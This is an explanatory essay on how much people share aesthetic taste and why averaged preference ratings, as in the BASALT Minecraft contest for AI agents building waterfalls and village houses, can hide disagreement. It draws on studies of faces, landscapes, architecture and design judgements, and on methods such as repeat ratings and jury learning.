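Suppose waterfall A beats waterfall B in 60% of comparisons, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.41. This could happen because each person would choose A six times out of ten, or because 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

| | Everyone leans slightly towards A | Two groups with fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons A wins | 60% | 60% |
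| Bradley–Terry gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| One rater gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

If each rater judges the pair only once, the data can't distinguish the two situations, yet they call for different decisions. In the first, replacing A with B would hardly matter to anyone. In the second, it would disappoint 60% of people and please the other 40%, so an agent that could build two waterfalls should build both.

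Fixed tastes can also make predictions wrong for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats a third waterfall, C, 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time. With fixed tastes, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how the two preferences overlap. At the low end, a majority prefers A to B, a different majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

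Three raters are enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose they rank three houses as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cabin | Farmhouse | Tower |
| 2 | Farmhouse | Tower | Cabin |
| 3 | Tower | Cabin | Farmhouse |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer the cabin to the farmhouse. Raters 1 and 2 prefer the farmhouse to the tower. Raters 2 and 3 prefer the tower to the cabin. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so they can't be turned into a ranking. A knockout contest would always produce a winner, but it would always be the house that entered last. For example, if the cabin first beats the farmhouse, it then loses to the tower.

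All three houses have an average rank of 2 and equal Bradley–Terry strengths. A reader who saw only those scores might conclude that people don't care which house the agent builds, although every rater has a clear favourite. Three raters ranking three houses at random would produce a cycle like this about 6% of the time, and shared taste would make it rarer.

### How far designers disagreed

For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) collected data that can show such divisions. They asked 20 designers to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made from 100 written descriptions. For each pair, designers had to rate one screen as better or much better than the other, and ties were not allowed.

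Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, a kappa of about 0.25. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as login pages and cameras (54 to 57%). Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 pairs of screens that divided the group most. Some preferred dark themes and others light ones. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted everything in view.

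Designers also used the scale differently. One chose "much better" in fewer than 1% of answers, and another chose it in more than 90%. If "much better" counts double, averaging gives the second designer nearly twice the influence of the first.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that professionals often disagree, but *DesignPref* may be weaker evidence of this than it looks, because its raters may not all have been professionals. *DesignPref* describes them as having at least a year of professional experience. A follow-up, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), reports identical agreement figures, so it seems to use the same data, but it describes raters ranging from students who had taken an introductory course to people whose jobs involved design. It is safer to treat the result as disagreement among people with some design training.

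Peng and colleagues also tested whether one person's answers predict that person's taste better than everyone's answers do. They trained a separate copy of UIClip, a model that scores screenshots, for each of the 20 designers, using that designer's 360 answers. On new pairs, these personal models were slightly more accurate than a single model trained on all 7,200 answers, although each was trained on a twentieth of the data. They predicted their designers' choices 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the single model.

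However, the pooled model predicted the exact answer on the four-point scale more often, at 41% against 34%. The follow-up's figures also imply that about 70% of choices matched the majority's, so a program that always knew the majority's choice would have beaten both models by a wide margin. Because both models failed to capture so much of the taste designers share, comparing them can't show how much is lost by averaging.

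The follow-up makes the personal advantage look smaller. Its method predicts a new user's choices by combining other people's answers about similar screens. It was right 61.1% of the time before it knew anything about the new user, and 62.05% of the time after that user had made eight comparisons.

In a live test with 12 new users, screens chosen by this method won about 60% of their comparisons, more than screens from any rival method. But Peng and colleagues didn't include a version that used the shared data without the user's eight answers, so shared taste may explain much of that success too.

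### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to an average is to publish the votes, with draws counted separately. Two waterfalls get equal scores whether raters split fifty to fifty or declare a hundred draws, but a split means that raters disagree, while draws mean that they see little difference.

Reporting the distribution of answers requires many answers about the same pair. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the overall pattern of answers settled. But with 15 raters, the margin of error on a 60% share is about 25 percentage points, and with 100 raters it is still about 10. BASALT spread its answers over many pairs, so it could not have published a useful distribution for each.

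Organisers can also report results by group, such as experienced builders and newcomers. This helps when the groups want different things from a house, but it may hide differences within each group. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, measured this problem using toxicity ratings of online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model that ignored who was rating was off by 0.90 points on average. Information about raters' groups, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81. Adding each rater's identity reduced it to 0.61, so individual differences mattered more than group membership.

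A third option is to model each rater's taste. A researcher could estimate how much each person values height, width and setting in a waterfall, and use that to predict their choice between two new ones. Most raters give too few answers for this, so the models also use information from similar people. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely too heavily on this information and predict typical opinions for someone with unusual taste.

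They use these individual predictions to let people choose a jury openly. Whoever runs the system specifies what kinds of people fill the twelve seats, for instance six women and six men. The program draws matching people from the original raters, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with 100 different draws and takes the median result as the verdict. It also shows how often the juries differed and finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

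Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries for such a system. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, but mostly kept its decisions on comments that raters agreed about. Raters disagreed 46% of the time about comments where the jury reversed the classifier, and 37% of the time about the rest.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxic comments, but they suggest that a poster designer could choose a jury from a particular artistic school. For a new house in a village, organisers might give four seats to architects, four to people who play there and four to newcomers. The jury would still average its members' opinions, but readers would know whose opinions counted and could object to the choice. Someone could pick a jury to get a favourable verdict, which is one reason to publish its membership.

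### When somebody still has to choose

Competition organisers need a rule for choosing a single winner from the votes, but they can announce that rule in advance and publish the full distribution of votes as well. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding decision by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions. A losing team can then learn from the published votes that, for example, 40% of raters preferred its work.

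An agent that builds one house faces a similar problem. It can ask a single player what they like, but if ten people share the village, it has to compromise, and the distribution of their ratings can show which compromises are available. Suppose six of them would give a tower 9 out of 10 and four would give it 2, while all ten would give a cottage 6. The tower has the higher average, 6.2 against 6.0, but the village might reasonably choose the cottage because nobody dislikes it.

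Careless answers are harder to deal with, because they also look like disagreement. If everyone prefers waterfall A but a fifth of raters click at random, the votes will split 90 to 10, and readers will wrongly conclude that some raters prefer B.

Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for getting a difficult batch. They then label a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. The second condition protects people who share a minority taste, but not someone whose taste is unique, because that person's answers, like those of someone clicking at random, match nobody else's.

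### Asking the same person twice

Repeat judgements can separate private taste from noise. Suppose raters score a set of waterfalls and score the same ones again a few weeks later. Different raters have only shared taste in common, while one rater's two scores have private taste in common as well. If the noise is independent each time,

correlation between different raters = shared part

correlation between one rater's two scores = shared part + private part

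If the first correlation is 0.3 and the second is 0.7, shared taste accounts for 30% of the variation, private taste for 40% and noise for 30%. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a general model of labelling, which separates stable differences between people from the effects of temporary conditions such as tiredness or distraction.

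People are fairly consistent when they rate the same images twice. *Beautiful secrets* (2022) cites studies in which the average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was about 0.7. In another study it describes, the median was 0.60 and individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90, though participants were under time pressure, which may have lowered the figures.

People's broad preferences can be much steadier than their opinions of single pictures. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) includes an analysis of 553 people who each rated at least 100 artworks. The researchers split the artworks into halves and measured each person's preference for abstract over figurative art in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.96, so this preference was clearly not noise.

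The *DesignPref* raters judged each pair once, so their low agreement could come from differences in personal taste, noise or both. When 13 of them rejudged the pairs that had divided raters most, they kept 92.7% of their choices. But they could see their earlier answers and had to explain them, so even someone who had first chosen at random might have kept and justified that choice.

Researchers seldom check whether raters are consistent by showing them the same items twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that reported such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing. The check can take little work. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of aesthetic ratings, researchers repeated 12 items of each type.

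*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for having people judge how similar two AI responses are. The researchers repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed, and included a few pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. If raters were comparing waterfalls, reversing the order would expose anyone who always clicks on the left, because that person would choose a different waterfall the second time.

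Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, suggests checking whether a rater's choices form a consistent order, which avoids the biases that come from repeating a question. A rater who prefers the cabin to the farmhouse, the farmhouse to the tower and the tower to the cabin has probably made a mistake. The check applies only to one person's answers, since the three raters above produced the same cycle as a group even though none of them made a mistake.

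Careful raters can be inconsistent too. Peng and colleagues point out in their follow-up that someone may focus on layout the first time and colour the second, and that each may favour a different screen. Repeating a question can show that an answer is unstable, but not why. Even so, repeating a tenth of the comparisons in BASALT would have been cheap, costing about $1,500 at the 2022 price of nearly $5 per answer.

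## How much of aesthetic judgement people share

The more people's tastes overlap, the better an average rating describes each of them. Psychologists have measured this overlap by having people rate the same pictures twice, and found that it depends heavily on what the pictures show.

### Splitting up the variation in ratings

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each score three waterfalls from 1 to 10, then score them again a week later. Each cell gives one person's two scores for one waterfall.

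| | Tall | Broad | Stepped | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 9 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 6, 5 | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | 5.5 |
| Chloe | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 4.5 |
| Waterfall's average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Part of the variation comes from differences between the waterfalls. The tall one averages a point above the overall mean of 5.5, and the stepped one a point below. Another part comes from how lenient the raters are, since Ana's scores average a point above the mean and Chloe's a point below. Chloe is strict but shares the group's taste, because her average scores for the three waterfalls are the same distances apart as the group's.

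Ben is neither strict nor lenient, and the broad waterfall is an average one, so we would expect him to give it 5.5 based on the averages. His two scores for it average 6.5. The extra point is private taste, his particular response to this waterfall. Each rater's two scores for the same waterfall also differ by a point, which is noise.

A single round of ratings would be enough to estimate the shared part, but not to tell Ben's private taste from a passing mood.

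To compare the four parts, researchers express each one as a variance:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall (shared taste) | 1.00 − 0.33 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Rater's leniency | 1.00 − 0.33 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Rater with waterfall (private taste) | 1.00 − 0.25 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Noise | two scores a point apart | 0.50 | 19% |

The estimate of private taste starts from the gaps between each person's average score for a waterfall and the score that the averages predict. Ana and Ben each have two gaps of one point, and Chloe has none. The squares add up to 4, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 1.00. Noise in an average of two scores accounts for 0.25 of that. The averages for the three waterfalls also have a variance of 1.00, but a third of it comes from private taste and noise that averaging over only three raters does not cancel out. The same correction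 applies to leniency.

The private share of stable taste is then

private / (private + shared) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.67) ≈ 0.53

This leaves out leniency, which is hard to classify. Chloe may give lower scores because she avoids high numbers, or because she likes waterfalls less than the others do. Counting leniency as private taste would raise the private share to 0.68. The classification hardly matters for a contest, because leniency cannot change Chloe's ranking of the waterfalls.

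### Faces

Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that reliable average ratings of faces can't settle how much people agree about who is attractive, though many researchers had taken them to show that people largely agree. He argued that the correlation between two raters can't settle it either. A correlation of 0.40 between two people sounds low, but if one person's ratings from two different weeks also correlate at only 0.40, everything stable in the ratings is shared.

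When Kramer and colleagues had people rate the gender of unfamiliar faces, raters' scores correlated at 0.79 with each other's and 0.87 with their own repeat ratings. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, which leaves much more room for personal impressions.

Hönekopp ran three experiments on attractiveness. Participants rated photographs of strangers from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order. One experiment used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces and a similarly mixed group of raters, to make differences in private taste as likely as possible. The table gives the share of the variance in ratings from each source. Small differences between sessions make up the rest.

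| | 77 white faces, 31 raters | 60 faces of mixed ethnicity, 31 raters | 54 white faces, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (shared taste) | 34% | 26% | 33% |
| Rater with face (private taste) | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| Rater's leniency | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Noise | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Private share, without leniency | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Private share, with leniency | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Shared and private taste were about equally strong, so the group average is a useful but fallible guide to an individual's taste. If both kinds of taste follow a bell curve, a person's settled preference between two random faces will match the group's about 75% of the time. In the mixed set, at least one rater ranked the most popular face first, but another ranked it 30th out of 60.

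Lenient raters seem to give higher scores partly because they find the faces more attractive. In the largest experiment, people looked longer at attractive faces, and those who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer. Hönekopp concludes that the generous raters did find the faces more attractive, but the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.31, and patient people might both look longer and rate more kindly.

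Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer led an online test with over 35,000 participants that gave a similar estimate. They put agreement and disagreement about attractiveness at roughly 50% each, Medical News Today reported.

### The range of quality changes the answer

The figure of one half depends on which faces people rate. Hönekopp split each set of faces into those with middling average ratings and those with high or low ones, then recalculated the private share. It rose to 0.84 for the middling faces and fell to 0.35 for the others.

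The variance from private taste was almost the same in both groups, at 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the rest. The variance from shared taste was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the rest. Sorting faces by their average ratings automatically produces some of this difference. But shared taste also accounts for little variance whenever a set of objects covers a narrow range of quality, because there are few differences in quality for people to agree on.

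Contests between agents should show the same effect. Raters will mostly agree while some agents build attractive waterfalls and others build none. Once every agent builds a decent one, private taste will decide more of the comparisons, even if nobody's taste has changed. This may be why the designers in Hopkins and colleagues' study disagreed more about landing pages once all the models could make acceptable ones. The private share measured on one year's entries is therefore a poor guide to the private share on the next year's entries.

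### Real scenes and abstract images

Taste in other subjects can vary far more from person to person. Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, compared preferences for photographs of real scenes with preferences for abstract images they had made for the study. Participants chose between pairs of pictures, and Vessel and Rubin correlated each participant's preferences with those of every other participant. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives the average agreement as 46% for real scenes and 20% for abstract images.

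Participants were consistent with themselves on both kinds of picture, so the low agreement about abstract images was not just noise. Vessel and Rubin propose that people respond mainly to what a picture means to them. Most people have similar associations with a beach or a car park, but not with an arrangement of coloured shapes. Preferences for real scenes also became highly individual in experiments that played down what the scenes meant.

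In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) repeated Hönekopp's method with 95 women, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings twice. Half of the women followed their own taste, and the other half judged how much people in general would like each picture.

| | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste |
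|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 45% | 51% | 16% | 18% |
| Private taste | 26% | 19% | 47% | 38% |
| Private share, without leniency | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Private taste was much stronger for the paintings than for the faces. The private share for faces was lower than Hönekopp found, perhaps because Leder and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that varied in appeal.

Asking participants to think of other people made little difference to how much they agreed about the paintings. The two groups' average scores correlated at only 0.64 for the paintings, compared with 0.98 for faces. People seem to know which faces others find attractive, but they don't seem to share a standard like this for abstract art. The participants who judged for others still disagreed, because they had different ideas of what others like. Organisers therefore can't count on removing private taste by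 asking what most people would like.

### Landscapes and buildings

A waterfall and a house both have recognisable meanings, so comparing real pictures with abstract ones doesn't separate them. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) instead compared natural subjects with man-made ones. In the first experiment, separate groups of people judged faces, natural landscapes, the outsides of buildings, interiors or artworks. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes two tasks, rating how pleasing the images were and rapidly pressing keys to keep favourites on the screen. Faces produced the most agreement on both tasks, followed by landscapes.

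The two sets of published figures measure different things. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated how well one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. Chamberlain's figures are lower and seem to describe the agreement between two individuals. A person's ratings correlate more highly with an average than with another individual's ratings, because an average contains less noise.

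The last two columns show how often two people would prefer the same image from a random pair, and how many raters would be needed for their average rating to have a reliability of 0.8. Both calculations treat Chamberlain's figures as correlations and assume that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Images | One person with the average | Two people | Same preference | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
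| Faces | 0.85 | 0.66 | 73% | 3 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 0.29 | 59% | 10 |
| Architecture | 0.38 outside, 0.40 inside | 0.12 | 54% | 30 |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.08 | 53% | 46 |

By these figures, an organiser would need about three times as many raters for buildings as for landscapes.

Different people judged each kind of image, so the members of some groups might have had more in common than the members of others. The second experiment therefore had the same people judge both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They again agreed with each other more about the landscapes, although they were equally consistent with themselves on both.

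Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people's everyday behaviour in similar ways, so people learn to value the same features in them. They suggest that buildings and artworks matter to different people in different ways, so people judge them by their own experience. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments measured how agreement differed between these categories and didn't test the cause.

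### How far the distinction holds

*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) offers modest support for the same conclusion. It reports on models that used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found a film from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers predicted other viewers' responses less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for *Home*, a documentary that shows the Earth from the air. Two films can differ in many other ways, which could also explain the gap.

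Bruder and colleagues tested the idea on voices and got a different result. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera, and speaking the words as if to an adult or a baby. Sixty-two people in Frankfurt rated every recording twice. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that raters would agree most about lullabies, because they considered these the most natural and universal kind of singing, and least about opera.

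| Style | One listener with the average | Private share, without leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a baby | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Lullaby | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Opera | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pop | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Speech to an adult | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, and more than about pop. Half of them liked opera, and Bruder and colleagues suspect that these people shared ideas about what good operatic singing sounds like. Listeners also agreed strongly about speech to babies, seemingly because they shared a dislike of it. Both explanations are speculative, and it is hard to justify calling a lullaby more natural than a pop song. Still, the result suggests that familiarity with a style can produce shared taste in something artificial. Experienced Minecraft players might therefore agree about houses more than the results for photographs of architecture would suggest.

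The kind of subject is also a poor guide to how much people will agree about the beauty of any one picture. For *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024), online participants suggested images whose beauty people would or wouldn't dispute, and others rated them from 1 to 7. A coral reef and a house both averaged 3.6, but the ratings of the house clustered around the middle (standard deviation 1.6), while those of the reef were more spread out (2.0). Pombo and colleagues picked these pictures as extreme examples, so they don't contradict the average difference between landscapes and buildings, but they show that people can disagree more about a natural subject than about a house.

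Average ratings also match some people's taste much better than others'. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019), an analysis of a large set of photographs found that the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while individuals correlated with each other at only about 0.40. Most people's average correlation with the other raters was between 0.2 and 0.5, but 15% were above that range and about 5% were below it.

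### Agreement across cultures

Most of these experiments took place in Europe or the United States, so some of the taste that appears to be shared may be specific to those places. For *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. Participants rated simple stimuli: rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, and pairs of notes played together or one after the other.

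People in different countries had similar preferences among rectangles (an average correlation of 0.84 between countries) and among curves (0.77). Squares were popular everywhere, and no country's participants showed a special liking for the golden ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Exceptions included straight lines, which Japanese participants liked and French participants liked least. Participants from different countries also agreed about which colours they preferred, mostly blues, but agreed much less about how far apart two colours should be (0.46). Preferences varied most between countries for melodies.

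These correlations compare whole countries, and national averages can match closely even when individuals within each country disagree. A rectangle also has none of the associations that seem to drive taste in real scenes. The study is good evidence that people in different countries share some simple preferences, but it can't show how much two people would agree about a village house.

Studies of art find that people from different cultures share some preferences and differ in others. In *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* (2016), Chinese and Western viewers responded differently to the two traditions' ways of showing perspective, but both groups valued landscapes above pictures of people. *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation* (2022) found that Western European and Indian participants both preferred representational fine art to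 abstract. They favoured their own culture in the performing arts but not in the fine arts. In Hönekopp's mixed set, people rated faces of their own ethnicity slightly higher than other faces (3.5 against 3.3).

Differences within a culture can also come from upbringing. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) examined how closely each person's ratings matched the group's. For abstract images, it attributed the differences between people entirely to their environments, including the environment that family members share. Some taste that looks personal may therefore be shared within a household.

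### What this suggests about waterfalls and houses

Vessel and colleagues' results give some reason to expect raters to agree more about a waterfall in the mountains than about a house. But those results concern photographs, and BASALT's raters watched agents at work in Minecraft. The waterfall is also partly artificial, since the agent chooses where to pour the water and how to frame the view.

A larger problem is that photographs of landscapes differ in what they show. The Max Planck Institute notes that people generally like open views, water and signs of human use, so a lake will tend to be rated above a dry plain. Every completed waterfall has water, and BASALT's raters compared two agents that had started from the same spot in the same world, so the two videos would share many of the features that people agree about in photographs. Raters might then agree less about two finished waterfalls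 than the landscape figures suggest.

Researchers can't test the prediction with BASALT's draw rates, because a draw can also mean that both agents failed. But they could test it with the published videos by taking still pictures of finished waterfalls and houses, having the same people rate both sets twice, and calculating the private share for each set. Leaving out failed attempts would keep agreement about completion from being counted as shared taste. The two sets would also need a similar range of quality, because Hönekopp's reanalysis shows that the range alone can move the private share from about a third to more than four-fifths.

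## Whether matching a style is easier to judge than beauty

The studies of taste in architecture measured how much people liked each building on its own. In BASALT's house task, raters also judge whether a new house fits in with its neighbours, which looks easier. They can compare the house with the rest of the village, but they have no agreed set of examples to use when judging whether a waterfall is beautiful. Examples only help, though, if raters agree on which features matter and how closely a new house should match them.

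### A copy can match too well

An agent could copy the house next door block for block, and the result would undeniably match the village's style. But the organisers preferred slight deviations to a perfect copy.

The raters may not have known what players were told about slight deviations. Milani and colleagues reprint the instructions for the players who recorded example games and the form that raters filled in. The remark about slight deviations is in the instructions but not in the form's task description. Raters had to say whose house "better matched the 'style' of the village". One rater could reasonably choose an exact copy, while another might mark it down for showing no invention. They would disagree because they understood the task differently, even if they had the same taste. The form also referred raters to example videos with explanations, which may have covered the point, but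 a sentence about deviations in the task description would have been safer.

Architects who extend historic buildings face the same pair of demands. US federal standards require new work to be "differentiated from the old" and also compatible with the old building's size, scale, features and massing (its overall shape and bulk). Planetizen's *From Contrast to Continuity* objects that the standards don't define how different the new work should be or give criteria for compatibility, and that people interpret them very differently. The article argues for a new approach to preservation, so it may overstate the confusion. Even so, the case shows that having a written rule and the old building to look at doesn't settle how different the new work should be.

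People who live among old buildings may not mind copies. In *Evaluation of fitness of design in urban historical context*, Wan Abdullah and Sotoudeh (2017) surveyed 204 residents of a historic urban area about new buildings there. The residents most preferred two approaches, "Literal Replication" and "Invention within Style". Judging by their names, the first copies existing buildings and the second creates a new design in the same style. If Minecraft players feel the same way, they won't penalise an exact copy unless somebody tells them to. The preference for deviations would then be the organisers' choice, not part of what most people mean by matching a style.

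Someone who wants a slight deviation will dislike both too little difference and too much. Suppose raters notice ten features of a house, and three agents each build a version. The first changes none of those features, the second changes two and the third changes five.

| Rater | Favourite number of changes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Copy, slight variation, bold variation |
| 2 | 2 | Slight variation, copy, bold variation |
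| 3 | 5 | Bold variation, slight variation, copy |

Each rater has a different favourite, but the slight variation beats each of the other two houses by two votes to one. If an odd number of voters differ only in their favourite point on a scale, and each likes a house less the further it is from that point in either direction, majority preferences can't form a cycle like the one between the cabin, the farmhouse and the tower. A dispute about how much to deviate is therefore easier to settle than many disputes about beauty.

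But this only works if raters measure deviation in the same way. If one rater thinks a new roof is a small change and another thinks it is a large one, they will rank the houses differently, and cycles become possible again.

### Sorting the features of a desert house

Suppose a desert village has five single-storey houses, each with sandstone walls, a flat roof, small windows and a door facing the path. Two raters might decide as follows what a new house must share with them.

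| Feature of the village houses | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstone walls | Must match | Must match |
| Flat roof | Must match | May vary |
| Single storey | May vary | Must match |
| Small windows | May vary | Larger would be better |
| Door facing the path | Must match | Must match |

Rater A thinks the houses look like desert houses because of their flat roofs, and that the same builders could easily have added a second floor. Rater B sees a low cluster of buildings in an open landscape, and thinks a tall house would dominate it while a small dome would add some interest.

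Suppose two agents each build a sandstone house, one with two storeys and a flat roof, the other with a single storey and a dome. Rater A prefers the two-storey house and Rater B prefers the domed one. They agree about the materials, height and roof of each house, so watching the videos again won't resolve their disagreement.

A larger village would give them more evidence. If builders chose flat roofs half the time, and each chose independently, all five houses would have flat roofs in only about one village in 32, so the flat roofs are probably not a coincidence. Finding one old house with two storeys would also give Rater B a reason to be less strict about height. But looking at more houses would only tell the raters what builders in the village usually do, not how much it matters if a new house is different.

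### What GDMC's judges wanted from a set of houses

In GDMC, the program builds the whole settlement, so it has to create a style as well as follow one. In the comments that Hervé and colleagues analysed, judges wanted houses to be similar enough to belong together, because too much variety made a settlement look haphazard. They also wanted enough variety to hold their interest and keep the houses from blending into one another. The researchers believe there is a "Goldilocks range" between too similar and too different, but they could not work out its limits from the comments.

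The settlements that judges liked often combined moderately varied houses with a few distinctive buildings, such as windmills. This suggests that how much one building should vary depends on the others. A windmill is memorable and helps visitors get their bearings, but it would not stand out if every building were as unusual.

Some features should vary and others should stay the same, so Hervé and colleagues tried to sort the features that judges mentioned into three groups:

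- features that should differ from building to building, to make the variety believable;
- features that make a building better, which the program should bring to a target level or improve as far as possible;
- stylistic choices, which the program should make once and then apply to every building.

They could often sort standards of quality from stylistic choices for a single judge. They couldn't produce one sorting that worked for all the judges, because the judges disagreed about which were which.

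This could affect scores. For example, one judge may think that any decent house has glass in its windows, while another may accept bare openings as part of a style if every house has them. A program that leaves out all the glass would lose marks with the first judge for poor quality and gain marks with the second for consistency. Adding glass to half the houses would raise the first judge's score and lower the second's.

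Hervé and colleagues' finding shows that people can disagree about what belongs to a style. They don't report how many judges disagreed or over which features, so the finding doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

The judges' expectations also changed over time. In GDMC's first year, judges thought it innovative for a program to swap its building materials to suit the biome, Minecraft's term for a climate zone such as desert or cold forest. Hervé and colleagues report that by the fourth year, judges were criticising the same technique as boring. The comments they analysed cover only the first three years, so the evidence for this change is less clear. If they are right, scores for fit partly reflect novelty, because sandstone suits a desert just as well in the fourth year as in the first.

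Judges can also compare a settlement with places outside the game. Hervé and colleagues give adobe-style houses in a desert and log houses in a cold forest as examples of good matches, though not the only possible ones. If the map had no houses before the program ran, a judge who expects adobe there must be drawing on real deserts or other Minecraft villages. BASALT's raters had a more definite reference because the village was already there.

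### How architects describe fit

Claims that a building suits its surroundings can rest on different features. Linda Groat, an architecture researcher, gives several examples in "Measuring the Fit of New to Old" (*Architecture* magazine, 1983). People said a town house in New York's Greenwich Village suited its context because of its materials, scale and proportions. The case for an addition to the Boston Public Library rested on its symmetrical layout and on a cornice (the moulding along the top of a wall) that lined up with the old one. The case for an addition to a private house rested on how it linked the house to the landscape.

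Groat drew up a checklist to make such claims easier to compare. It divides a design into six elements.

| | Outside | Inside |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Position on the site, paths, distance from the street | Layout of rooms and corridors |
| Massing | Shape, complexity, roofline | Arrangement of partitions and heavy furniture |
| Style | Windows, colour, materials, ornament | Colour, materials and ornament of the interior |

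Architects rate each element on a scale from contrast with the surroundings to replication of them. Groat used an 11-point scale but thought rough labels such as "moderate contrast" would often be enough. An alumni centre at the University of Michigan, for instance, closely replicates its neighbours in style and in its position on the site. It replicates their massing only moderately, mainly because its gabled roof runs at right angles to theirs. Enderis Hall, at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, contrasts strongly with its surroundings in space, massing and style.

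The checklist would help the two raters in the desert village. They could agree that the two-storey house replicates the materials and contrasts in height, and that the domed house contrasts in roofline. They would then know what they disagree about. But the checklist only describes a design. It doesn't score the design, rank the six elements by importance or set a correct amount of replication. The article also doesn't report how closely different people's ratings agree.

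Groat also asks architects to decide which surroundings they mean, from the building next door to a whole region. A building in Huelva, Spain, has the white stucco and ironwork balconies of southern Spain but doesn't relate specifically to any building nearby. By Groat's account it still suits its context, though a rater who looked only at the neighbouring buildings might disagree. Raters could disagree in the same way if an agent in Minecraft built a typical desert house in a village whose houses were unusual. Asking them to judge the house against "the other houses in this village" would remove the ambiguity.

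Some arguments for fit don't depend on resemblance. Groat's chapter *Contextual compatibility in architecture* (1988) describes the dispute over the glass pyramid that I. M. Pei designed for the courtyard of the Louvre in Paris. Opponents thought it would intrude on a historic place. Supporters replied that it would be pleasingly insubstantial and that a pyramid was an apt reference to Napoleon I, who campaigned in Egypt and helped open part of the Louvre as a museum. A person can know this history and still think the pyramid looks wrong there. Comparing its materials or roofline with those of the palace would not resolve the disagreement.

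### Why architects and laypeople see different buildings

Experts and laypeople may also see different qualities in the same physical features. In *Progressive Architecture* (1979), Groat and the psychologist David Canter reported that 20 architects and 20 accountants reacted quite differently to 24 modern and postmodern buildings. In *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently* (2002), Gifford, Hine and colleagues looked for the source of such differences.

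Architects and laypeople rated 42 large contemporary buildings for overall aesthetic quality and for six properties: complexity, clarity, friendliness, originality, meaningfulness and ruggedness. Separately, the researchers had 59 physical features of each building scored. They then used a lens model from psychology, which treats judgements as based on visible clues. They first estimated how strongly each physical feature is associated with a property such as friendliness, and then how strongly that property is associated with the aesthetic rating.

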